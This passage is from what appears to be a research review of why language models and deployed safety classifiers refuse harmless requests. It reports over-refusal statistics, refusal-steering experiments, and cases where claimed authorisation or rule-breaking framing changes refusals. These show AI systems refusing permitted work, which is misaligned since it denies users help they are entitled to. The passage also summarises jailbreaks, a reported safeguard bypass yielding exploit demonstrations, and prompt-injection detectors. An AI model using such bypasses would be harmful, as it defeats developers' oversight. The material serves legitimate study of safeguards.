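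To test for cause, the researchers adjusted the activations in two ways. Applying the same adjustment to every task cut over-refusals from 55% to 25%, but it cut correct refusals of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Fitting the adjustment to each task cut over-refusals from 55% to zero and correct refusals from 65% to 30%. The task-specific adjustment was more selective, removing 1.57 percentage points of over-refusal for each point of correct refusals lost, compared with 0.67 for the general one. The result is useful evidence about how refusal works, but even the task-specific adjustment would make a poor safety fix because the model lost more than half of its correct refusals.

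The researchers also looked for a single component responsible for over-refusals. They tested attention heads, which move information between tokens, one at a time by replacing each head's output with the output it produced on a prompt the model had answered. No head changed the decision in more than 3 of 49 cases. The researchers suggest that the refusal decision is spread over many components.

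### How much the clusters explain

The clustering of translation requests is unsurprising because every translation prompt used the same instruction, so the prompts shared words as well as a task. A simple classifier could identify the task with 80% accuracy from the first layer and 99% by the sixth, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* attributes to the shared wording. The researchers would have to phrase each instruction in several ways to separate the task frame from its wording. A refused translation would also sit among the other translations whether a word in the text, its topic or the frame caused the refusal.

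The over-refusals in the main analysis also came from only two tasks. The analysis used an initial set of five frames, and all 48 over-refusals in that set came from translation (28) and sentiment analysis (20). In the larger set, only six frames produced enough over-refusals to analyse.

The results for other models are weaker still. The researchers computed a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of the whole collection a single direction could capture:

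| Model | Gap (points) | Harmful refusals captured | Over-refusals captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.8 | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 73.5% | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3 | 78.9% | 74.6% |

In Llama, one direction summarises harmful refusals well and over-refusals badly, as we would expect if over-refusals depended on the task. In the other two models, one direction summarises both about equally well. The average directions for over-refusal and harmful refusal were also closer in Gemma (cosine similarity 0.90) than in Llama (0.67). Clustering by task appeared in all three models, but the researchers accept that they have established task-dependent over-refusal only for Llama.

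Training is one possible reason for the difference. *Different fine-tuning objectives* compares three training methods and reports that each produces a different internal mechanism for refusal. All the models here are also small, so the same pattern may not hold in current commercial models.

Even clearly separate directions might have similar effects on behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 refusal directions in three models, from categories such as hate speech, crime, incomplete requests and over-refusals on XSTest. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on refusals, which rose together for harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. For example, the direction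 from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one from XSTest produced warnings about safety and illegality.

At the strengths Joad and colleagues report in most detail, the models refused almost everything, which would hide differences between the directions. But weaker settings showed broadly the same trade-off. Suppressing individual directions had much more varied effects than adding them. The suppression results fit the selective result in Llama better, since that experiment also reduced refusals. So the directions are not interchangeable, but the angle between two of them poorly predicts what each one does.

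In experiments by Park and colleagues, the residuals contained no general harm signal at the layer where the researchers added them, but they usually increased that signal in later layers. Two features can therefore be separate at one layer and still interact in later ones. A task frame might affect how strongly a model represents harm even if the two look independent in the middle of the network.

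### Harmful content and alarming words

Refusals are still related to harm, even if over-refusals can occur without a strong harm signal. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), one model refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and only 12% of harmless requests with them. This suggests that refusals are not mainly a reaction to vocabulary. However, harmful content here includes a dangerous topic, so the comparison does not show that the model was responding to hazard rather than to the topic.

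Individual words can still strongly affect whether a model refuses a borderline request. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They took 130 harmful requests that all the models had answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took harmless prompts that a model had refused from the hard subset of OR-Bench, and replaced one word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. This lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

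These results are compatible because the prompts differ. A plainly harmful request contains many signs of harm, not just one word. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues chose were already close to the boundary between answering and refusing, or on the wrong side of it, where a small change can affect the outcome.

Adding a word can also change how a model interprets the whole request, so a refusal may not be a reaction to the word alone. In one test, researchers added highly sensitive words, such as terms for sexual crimes, to 20 harmless prompts that a four-billion-parameter model almost never refused. This raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The model apparently interpreted the altered prompts as different requests, and some of its refusals may be reasonable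 responses to those requests.

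## Do rules, exemptions and delegated decisions trigger refusals by themselves?

No published experiment appears to test this directly by holding hazard fixed and changing only whether a task contains a rule, an exemption and someone who decides who qualifies. The closest studies cover requests to break rules, claims of permission, harmless text that resembles an instruction, and grammatical patterns. Each overlaps with this structure in some way, but also differs in other ways that could explain the refusals.

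### Requests for help breaking a rule

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested 18 model configurations on 1,290 requests for help getting round a rule. A language model wrote the requests, and the rules came from 19 kinds of authority, including governments, schools, landlords and people with delegated authority. Most requests gave a good reason for breaking the rule: the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user's circumstances justified an exception. The control requests involved fair rules that people ought to follow.

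The models gave usable help with 24.6% of the requests that had a good reason and 4.2% of the controls. The remaining 75.4% overstates the rate of flat refusals, because it includes sympathetic replies that pointed the user to legal channels.

Models helped least often (22.7% of cases) when the user had a justified exception to the rule, and most often (32.9%) when the authority behind the rule was illegitimate. In the exception cases the rule itself is sound, so a model that weighed the merits of each rule would be more reluctant to help break it. This is a simpler explanation for the low rate than exemptions themselves making refusals more likely.

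Dangerous subject matter explains some of the refusals. An automated check marked 57.4% of the requests as needing knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to attack a computer system. Models still failed to help with 59.6% of the rest. The merits of the rule did affect their responses in these safer cases, where they helped 33.3 percentage points more often with a good reason than without one.

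Every request in the study asks for help breaking a rule. The study has no matching set of requests without a rule, so it cannot show how much the presence of a rule contributes to refusals. The school with the attendance policy also differs from these requesters because it wants to write a rule, not get around one.

### Claims of authorisation in a cyber defence competition

A user who claims to be authorised is closer to the structure in question, because they are in effect claiming an exemption from the model's rules. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) looked for such claims in 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were for sanctioned defensive work.

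The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These are all 2024 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers had the authorisation language removed from these requests, with instructions to preserve the technical content, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones. If models have learned this distrust, a claim of permission would itself trigger refusals.

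The first comparison is observational. Students may have been more likely to mention the competition when their request sounded dangerous, and the danger could then explain the refusals. The second comparison avoids this problem, but Campbell and colleagues describe rewriting requests that a model had refused and report no second run of the unchanged versions. A model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so some of these requests might have succeeded without the rewriting.

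The rewriting could also change more than the claim. In the published example, it changed a "competition try-out" to a "challenge" and the aim of training "our cyber athletes" to improving "our skills". The new version still mentioned a cybersecurity event, so it lost only part of its context.

The authorisation label was also broad. It covered explicit phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side) and "authorized", but it included weaker ones such as "our network", which is hardly a claim to an exemption. Even so, the published percentages imply that only about 6% of requests, or roughly 140, had the label. The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% would then be a difference of about 11 requests.

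Errors in counting refusals are another concern. The researchers searched the replies for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", so a helpful reply that explained what a tool could be used for would count as a refusal. In a sample of 200 replies, this method classed 50% as refusals, while a majority vote of three human readers classed 35% as refusals. The two methods gave the same result for 80% of the replies. Answers about malware and attack tools are the most likely to contain the phrases, so the errors could exaggerate differences between groups as well as the overall rate.

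The refusal rate fell when the claimed exemption was removed and the task was meant to stay the same, so the result still suggests that claiming an exemption causes refusals. But the evidence is weak, and it is weaker for exemptions in general.

### What predicted the refusals

Campbell and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting which requests a model would refuse, and vocabulary initially seemed important. Requests with terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The rate was 50% for requests with both such a term and an authorisation signal, compared with 28.7% for those with such a term alone, but the published rates imply that only about ten requests had both.

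The researchers trained predictors on different kinds of information and evaluated each one by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.

| Information given to the predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings and all labels | 0.842 |
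| Text embeddings only | 0.827 |
| All labels | 0.669 |
| Type of model | 0.623 |
| Offensive terms and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Task category | 0.569 |

A text embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Refused requests also tended to have similar embeddings. On average, 32.7% of the ten requests nearest to a refused request were refused too, compared with 12.3% of the ten nearest to an answered request.

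The task categories included malware analysis, firewall configuration and system hardening (making a system's settings more secure). If models refused certain kinds of task regardless of the details, the category should have predicted refusals fairly well. An AUC of 0.569 is barely better than chance, which is evidence against a simple explanation based on task structure.

Refusal rates ranged from 43.8% for system hardening to zero for log analysis, but a category with a high rate helps the predictor only if it contains a large share of the refusals. The overall rate was 12.2%, so the categories with high rates were probably small.

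The categories were also too crude to test abstract structure. The researchers assigned them by keyword, and the categories mostly describe subject matter. A request for firewall rules with exceptions and an administrator to approve them would be in the same category as a request to block a single port. Models could therefore respond strongly to exemptions without the figure for task category reflecting it.

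The embeddings, by contrast, capture too much. They reflect a request's words, subject and phrasing, and perhaps its structure, so the 0.827 could come from any of these. Campbell and colleagues conclude that refusals depend on similarity in meaning to harmful content, but they did not measure how close the requests were to harmful ones. They also leave open what the boundary between refused and answered requests represents.

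### Stated contexts and purposes in newer models

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a partial replication with newer models and a better design. The researchers gave five models the same 50 security tasks with and without a claimed context, such as coursework, defence of the user's own software, or a client's test with written authorisation. Each task had three stages: finding a flaw in some code, demonstrating the flaw, and building a working attack. They classed the first stage and the less risky demonstrations as safe, and everything else as risky.

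Adding a context affected the models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 39 of the 73 safe requests (53.4%) without a context and between 27 and 37 with one, with coursework reducing the number most. It refused all the risky requests either way. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive, as its refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% without a context to between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. The other three models changed little.

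A claimed context can therefore raise refusals, lower them or make no clear difference, depending on the model. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The refusals may also have a different source than those in the competition study. In the full test of 430 tasks, provider filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals by commercial models, so these results mostly reflect classifier blocks.

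In the full test, three security experts also rated how far each demonstration would take someone towards a working attack. Five of the seven commercial models refused every demonstration, including the 157 that the experts placed in the two lowest of four risk levels. Claude Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the low-risk demonstrations (93.0%) than of the high-risk ones (75.8%).

Pairs of experts gave exactly the same rating only 52.5% of the time, although 82.4% of pairs agreed on safe versus risky. But inaccurate ratings can't explain why a safeguard refuses everything. These safeguards apparently responded to the kind of output the user requested, which is closer to a task frame than to an abstract structure.

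Stated purposes affect refusals outside security too. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude declined to carry out the core of a questionable experiment on another AI system in 15–17% of cases, but in 51% when the user said it was not for research. For Kimi, a Chinese model, the rate rose from 13–18% to 55%. This suggests a legitimate purpose can make refusals less likely. But saying that an experiment is not for research may itself look suspicious, and some of these refusals may be correct because the request was arguably harmful.

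### Harmless text that looks like an instruction

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to an AI system in material that it reads, such as an email or a web page. Some developers screen this material with small safety classifiers called prompt-injection detectors. Plenty of harmless text also gives instructions, so researchers can also use these detectors to study whether the form of a text triggers a block.

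*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced a test called NotInject, built around 113 words that are more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. It has 339 harmless sentences, each with one, two or three of these words. In a typical example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to "ignore" a warning. Four open detectors each classified fewer than 60% of the sentences as harmless.

Li and Liu's own detector, which they later renamed PIGuard, does better on this test. After initial training, they ran it on each word or word fragment in its vocabulary on its own and noted which ones it flagged. They then added 1,000 harmless examples that used these words and trained the detector again.

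Other classifiers now do fairly well on NotInject too. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite classifier wrongly flagged 1.77% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The others in the paper stayed below 4%. NotInject varies words, so neither the early failures nor the later improvement shows how detectors respond to structure.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) comes closer by testing detectors on harmless prompts that imitate the form of an injection. One detector scored above 0.98 on ordinary test data, on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. It still blocked about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public collections. Shire and Kim report that the main cause was injection-like surface structure, and that the source of the prompt had a smaller, separate effect.

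Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had prepared similarly, but many remained on the public prompts. The detector may have learned to recognise the added examples without learning what makes an instruction harmless. The public prompts are also deliberately difficult, so the one-third figure doesn't estimate how often false positives occur in everyday use.

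Technical writing seems especially likely to be flagged by mistake. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 5.7% for one set of defences. Most of the false positives were legitimate text with instruction-like language, such as documentation of system commands.

However, false alarms are not always caused by text that resembles an instruction. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on data that software tools return to AI agents. The test replayed the correct steps of each task with no attack present, so all the data was harmless. One of the detectors, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of 339 tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, and one was a short confirmation that a password had been updated.

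When Liu removed the field names from tool outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught almost the same share of attacks. Removing web markup from software documentation lowered the rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. Neither change affected the hazard, so this is good evidence that form alone can trigger a block, though formatting is a much simpler kind of form than a pattern of roles and relations.

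These errors are also avoidable. Among the newest detectors in the same test, Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 outputs and Wolf Defender flagged 0.9%. Liu found that detectors work best on material in the same form as their training data.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

For structure to trigger refusals, a model would first have to learn to associate the form of a request with something else, such as danger. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can learn this kind of association with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. A model trained on many geography questions that share one sequence may come to treat the sequence itself as a sign of geography.

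Researchers created 21,606 training examples from facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own template, so grammar and subject were always paired. They then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, and tested whether the models could complete the same facts in a template from another subject area.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with the usual template | Accuracy with another subject's template |
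|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% |

The facts were the same in both conditions, so the models were relying heavily on the familiar pattern, and using a larger model did not solve this problem. Replacing key words with their opposites barely affected accuracy as long as the template stayed the same. In the largest model, accuracy was 93% with both synonyms and antonyms. It fell to 13% with random words in the same grammatical pattern, so meaning still had some effect.

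Shaib and colleagues built the correlation into the training data, so the experiment shows that models can learn it but not how often they do. They also found signs of it in existing models. On a tweet-sentiment test, for example, a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 85% when the researchers reworded a familiar template with synonyms and 48% when they used a template from another task.

A rule with exemptions is harder to detect than a sentence pattern, because it can appear as a paragraph, a table or a list of clauses. A model would have to recognise how the rule and its exemptions relate before it could associate that structure with refusing. We don't know whether refusal training leads models to make that association.

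### A test that crosses hazard with structure

A decisive experiment would include both harmless and dangerous requests, each with and without the structure being tested. The harmless requests could be for the school's attendance rule, with and without its exemptions and officer. The dangerous requests would either be plain or use the same arrangement of rule, exemption and officer.

The results might look like this. All four figures are invented for illustration.

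| Invented refusal rates | Plain request | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | 10% |
| Harmful | 90% | 92% |

Overall, hazard affects refusal far more than structure does. The row averages are refusal rates of 6% for harmless requests and 91% for harmful ones, 85 percentage points apart. The column averages are 46% for plain requests and 51% for structured ones, only 5 points apart. A researcher who reported only these averages might conclude that structure hardly matters.

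However, adding the structure to harmless requests makes refusal five times as likely. The safeguard would refuse 100 out of 1,000 harmless requests with the structure, compared with 20 out of 1,000 without it. A safeguard can therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones well and still refuse one kind of harmless request much more often than another.

The effect on harmful requests might look small only because a rate of 90% has little room to rise. We can allow for this by comparing odds, where the odds of refusal are p / (1 − p) for a refusal rate p. The structure multiplies the odds by

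(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 5.4

for harmless requests and by

(0.92 / 0.08) / (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 1.3

for harmful ones. In this invented case, structure really would affect harmless requests more.

Testing this is hard because it requires changing one thing at a time. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a useful method for changing the hazard while keeping the surrounding words nearly the same. A language model splits a harmful instruction into a template, an action and its object, then fills the same template with a harmless action and object.

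To vary the structure, researchers would need closely matched requests on many subjects besides schools. They should add the exemption and the deciding officer in separate steps, since either could cause the refusals. People who don't know the purpose of the study could check that the hazard stays the same. Researchers would also need to run each request several times.

Such a test does not need to be large if the effect is as big as in the example. By the standard formula, about 140 different requests in each harmless group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 requests per group.

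The test should also separate exemptions written in a document from exemptions that users claim for themselves. A user who claims to be authorised gives information, true or false, about who is asking and why. This can change how likely an answer is to cause harm, which the experiment is supposed to hold fixed. The attendance policy avoids this problem because its exemptions apply to pupils, and nobody is asking the model to make an exception to its own rules.

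## Why do deployed safety classifiers block requests judged probably harmless?

A safety classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request by mistake, and sometimes because its developer set it to block requests of that kind. Developers of the strongest models accept many wrong blocks so that they miss fewer of the rare requests that could contribute to a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic has described this choice in some detail for Claude Fable 5, including how it later reduced the blocks.

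### From written rules to a score

Anthropic bases its safety classifiers on a constitution, a set of written rules for what to block and what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the method. Researchers generate training examples from the rules, then add altered versions of those examples and a large pool of harmless requests and answers to reduce false positives. They train one classifier to check requests and another to check the model's answer as it appears, so a block can come halfway through a reply. To change what the system blocks, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

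A safeguard built on a constitution is a case of delegated adjudication, like the school's attendance policy. The constitution sets a rule (block help with dangerous biology) and some exemptions (such as explaining a blood test), and the classifier decides which applies. It usually has to decide from the text alone, without anything like the doctor's note an attendance officer can ask for. Attackers can also word harmful requests to resemble exempt ones.

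The trained classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold. Suppose the score p were an accurate probability that a request is harmful. If answering a harmful request costs M and blocking a harmless one costs B, then blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × B

which is the same as p > B / (B + M). If a missed harmful request is 999 times as costly as a wrong block, the threshold is 0.1%, and the system should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Real scores are not exact probabilities, and nobody can put a reliable price on a pandemic, but the calculation shows why a developer might knowingly block harmless requests. It also shows why fallback matters. A user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets no answer, so B is smaller and the developer can justify a lower threshold.

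Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block. Because the probe selects conversations by topic, the second stage has to separate the dangerous requests from the rest.

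Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges that it had collected and altered to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most (prompts that trick a model or its safeguards), along with attacks written by automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since these make large-scale abuse possible. As in refusal training, the classifiers could learn to treat ordinary programming as a sign of harm if the harmless examples included few long coding sessions.

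### The safety margin and the rarity of attacks

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safety margin makes classifiers block any request that does not look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any of its earlier launches.

The margin is meant partly to catch disguised harmful requests. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 0.9, but rewording lowers its score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would let the reworded request through. A threshold of 0.3 would block it, along with every harmless request in the margin between 0.3 and 0.5. A jailbreak that only just gets past the lower threshold is likely to reach material in the margin, which is mostly harmless.

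Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of these and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct. The table adds two variations, also with invented figures.

| Assumptions, per million requests | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
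|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful, 1% false positive rate | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 100 harmful, 1% false positive rate | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 harmful, 0.15% false positive rate | 950 | about 1,500 | 39% |

In the first row, the classifier allows 99% of harmless requests and reduces the number of harmful requests answered from 1,000 to 50. Yet about ten in every eleven requests it blocks are harmless. A long list of absurd blocks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is only matching words. To judge the classifier, we would also need to know how many harmless requests it allowed and how many harmful ones it caught.

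### The launch of Fable 5 and the July change

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). It said it had tuned them conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Requests they caught went to Claude Opus 4.8. The company also gave a small group of cyber defenders the same underlying model with looser safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

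The biology block was by far the broadest. Classifiers on earlier Claude models covered only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research outside that set, and because models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, its new models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use that virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one.

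There was some evidence that the launch safeguards resisted attack. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. Their method got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

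Anthropic then tested whether this gave an attacker anything new. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, which suggests that an attacker would gain little or no new capability. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. It acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

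### Four categories of cybersecurity work

After the return, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing or debugging malware, evading security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, building exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block until the company can limit access to known good actors |
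| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, configuring firewalls, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, though the margin may still catch some |

The categories mainly sort requests by the type of activity and how much it helps attackers compared with defenders. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Similar requests can receive opposite classifications. For example, debugging an ordinary program is benign and debugging malware is prohibited, but taking malware apart is benign.

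Legitimate and harmful versions of high-risk work may involve exactly the same steps. Anthropic writes that they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the classifier can't establish from a claim in the prompt. Leaving the question to the model wouldn't be safe either. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

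Uplift affects the table's categories mainly for vulnerability finding, where the category depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. This test tracks hazard more closely than the type of activity does, but it is difficult to apply in advance because a request to look for flaws in some code does not show how hard they are to find.

Anthropic relies much more on uplift in its draft scale for grading jailbreaks, published alongside the categories. In one example, a jailbreak leads a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021 this would have been serious, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw then. The same jailbreak would now score zero for uplift, since every scanner detects the flaw. A fixed list of activities becomes outdated as such changes occur, unless someone keeps revising it.

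None of the four categories covers rules, exemptions or the people who decide on them. If one of these classifiers blocked the school's attendance policy, that would be an error, not a result of the classifiers' published policy.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, it had rewritten the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The biggest gains were for everyday health and educational questions, such as those about symptoms or lab results, and doctors could also get more help with clinical work. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

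The scope of the 85% figure is unclear. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first claim is much larger because it also covers requests from professional researchers.

The September announcement is similarly ambiguous about cybersecurity. It reports 60% fewer false positives and, later in the text, 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Some of the drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Allowing an activity reduces blocks even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

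The permission covers source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that users normally receive. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. The form of the material is thus a clue to the user's purpose, and the classifier can identify it before the search begins, when it cannot yet tell how difficult the flaw is to find.

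Other results in the system card are better evidence that the classifier itself improved. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of the defensive coding tasks than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. In a separate test, its classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples. So false positives fell without an obvious loss of protection, although a test with almost perfect scores can't show small differences in what the classifiers miss.

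Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had greater cyber capabilities, and cybersecurity remained the harder area. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers with the lowest false positive rates as of September were those for biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, a list that did not include cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's many cyber blocks in GlobeBench also suggest that the margin was still substantial.

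Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early testing across three Anthropic products found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and the company described the safeguards as equally robust. Combined with the earlier reported reductions, these would put cyber blocks at 16% of their level under Fable 5 (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks at 9% of their level at launch (0.15 × 0.6). These are only rough estimates because the measures cover different products and kinds of block.

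Fable 5.2 still blocks simulated attacks on a client's systems, exploit writing and most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need help with these tasks to apply for access to Mythos.

### Blocks by other developers' safeguards

Outside tests allow a limited comparison with OpenAI and Google. Jordan found substantial classifier blocking only for Claude Opus 5, but Jordan's prompts covered many subjects. On the security tasks that Saebo and colleagues used, filters and fallbacks caused nearly all the refusals by commercial models, regardless of company.

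Anthropic is therefore not the only company that heavily filters security work, though its filters appear stricter than OpenAI's on these tasks. The tests measured only what the safeguards stopped, so they cannot show whether OpenAI or Google chose a safety margin deliberately, or how wide it is.

### A deliberate price or a failure to recognise hazard

Anthropic says it accepted extra blocks in order to resist disguised misuse, but some security researchers described the launch version's blocking as much cruder. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that Fable rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Anthropic's own categories list secure coding as benign, but another researcher, Matt Suiche, reported that asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards.

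Both accounts can be correct. A classifier that could perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they were disguised, would need no safety margin. Developers add one because the scores of the two groups overlap. They choose how cautiously to treat the overlap, but its size depends on how well the classifier recognises hazard. A very wide margin is therefore both a deliberate choice and a sign that the classifier is not very good at telling the two groups apart.

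Blocks on harmless requests can fall because the developer raised the classifier's threshold or because the classifier improved. Raising the threshold alone also makes the classifier miss more harmful requests, while a better classifier can avoid that tradeoff, so the change in missed harmful requests helps to partly separate the two causes. The August update seems to have combined both. Anthropic says the update made the classifier better at distinguishing benign from dual-use questions, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving to leave a narrower margin. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

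Even so, the August change is strong evidence that many of the blocks at launch were avoidable. If fallbacks fell by 85% on similar traffic, then the later classifier would have allowed about 85 of every 100 requests blocked at launch. Some of these may have been harmful requests that it missed, but the examples Anthropic gives are mostly ordinary questions about health and schoolwork.

The improvement took about eight weeks from the launch, and the model was offline for nearly three of those weeks. Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. This is a good argument with respect to users in other fields, who got the model sooner. Biology students would have had to use an older model either way, so they lost little compared with a delay.

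A fairer comparison is with a launch on the same date with better exemptions. Anthropic should not have needed a new discovery to recognise that questions about lab results are usually harmless. Exempting them without giving attackers an easy disguise was harder and required new training data and further testing. Staff time was also limited. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cyber safeguards. Earlier work on biology could probably have prevented the blocks on everyday health questions, but it is much less clear that the company could safely have allowed requests about virology or molecular design.

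The added risk is harder to estimate. In the invented example above, cutting the false positive rate by 85% would unblock about 8,500 harmless requests per million. If the same change lowered the share of harmful requests caught from 95% to 94%, ten more harmful requests would get through, or one for about every 850 harmless requests unblocked. That would be a good trade if the extra answers contained only textbook biology, but a terrible one if a single answer gave real help towards a weapon. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate.

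The case for the July tightening is weaker. Programmers got more false alarms, and the classifier blocked a technique that had produced nothing that older models couldn't. Blocking it may have helped restore access to Fable 5, and a small bypass might have led someone to a more serious one. But by Anthropic's own tests, the blocked behaviour posed very little danger.

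## Do refusals of biology requests follow the hazard?

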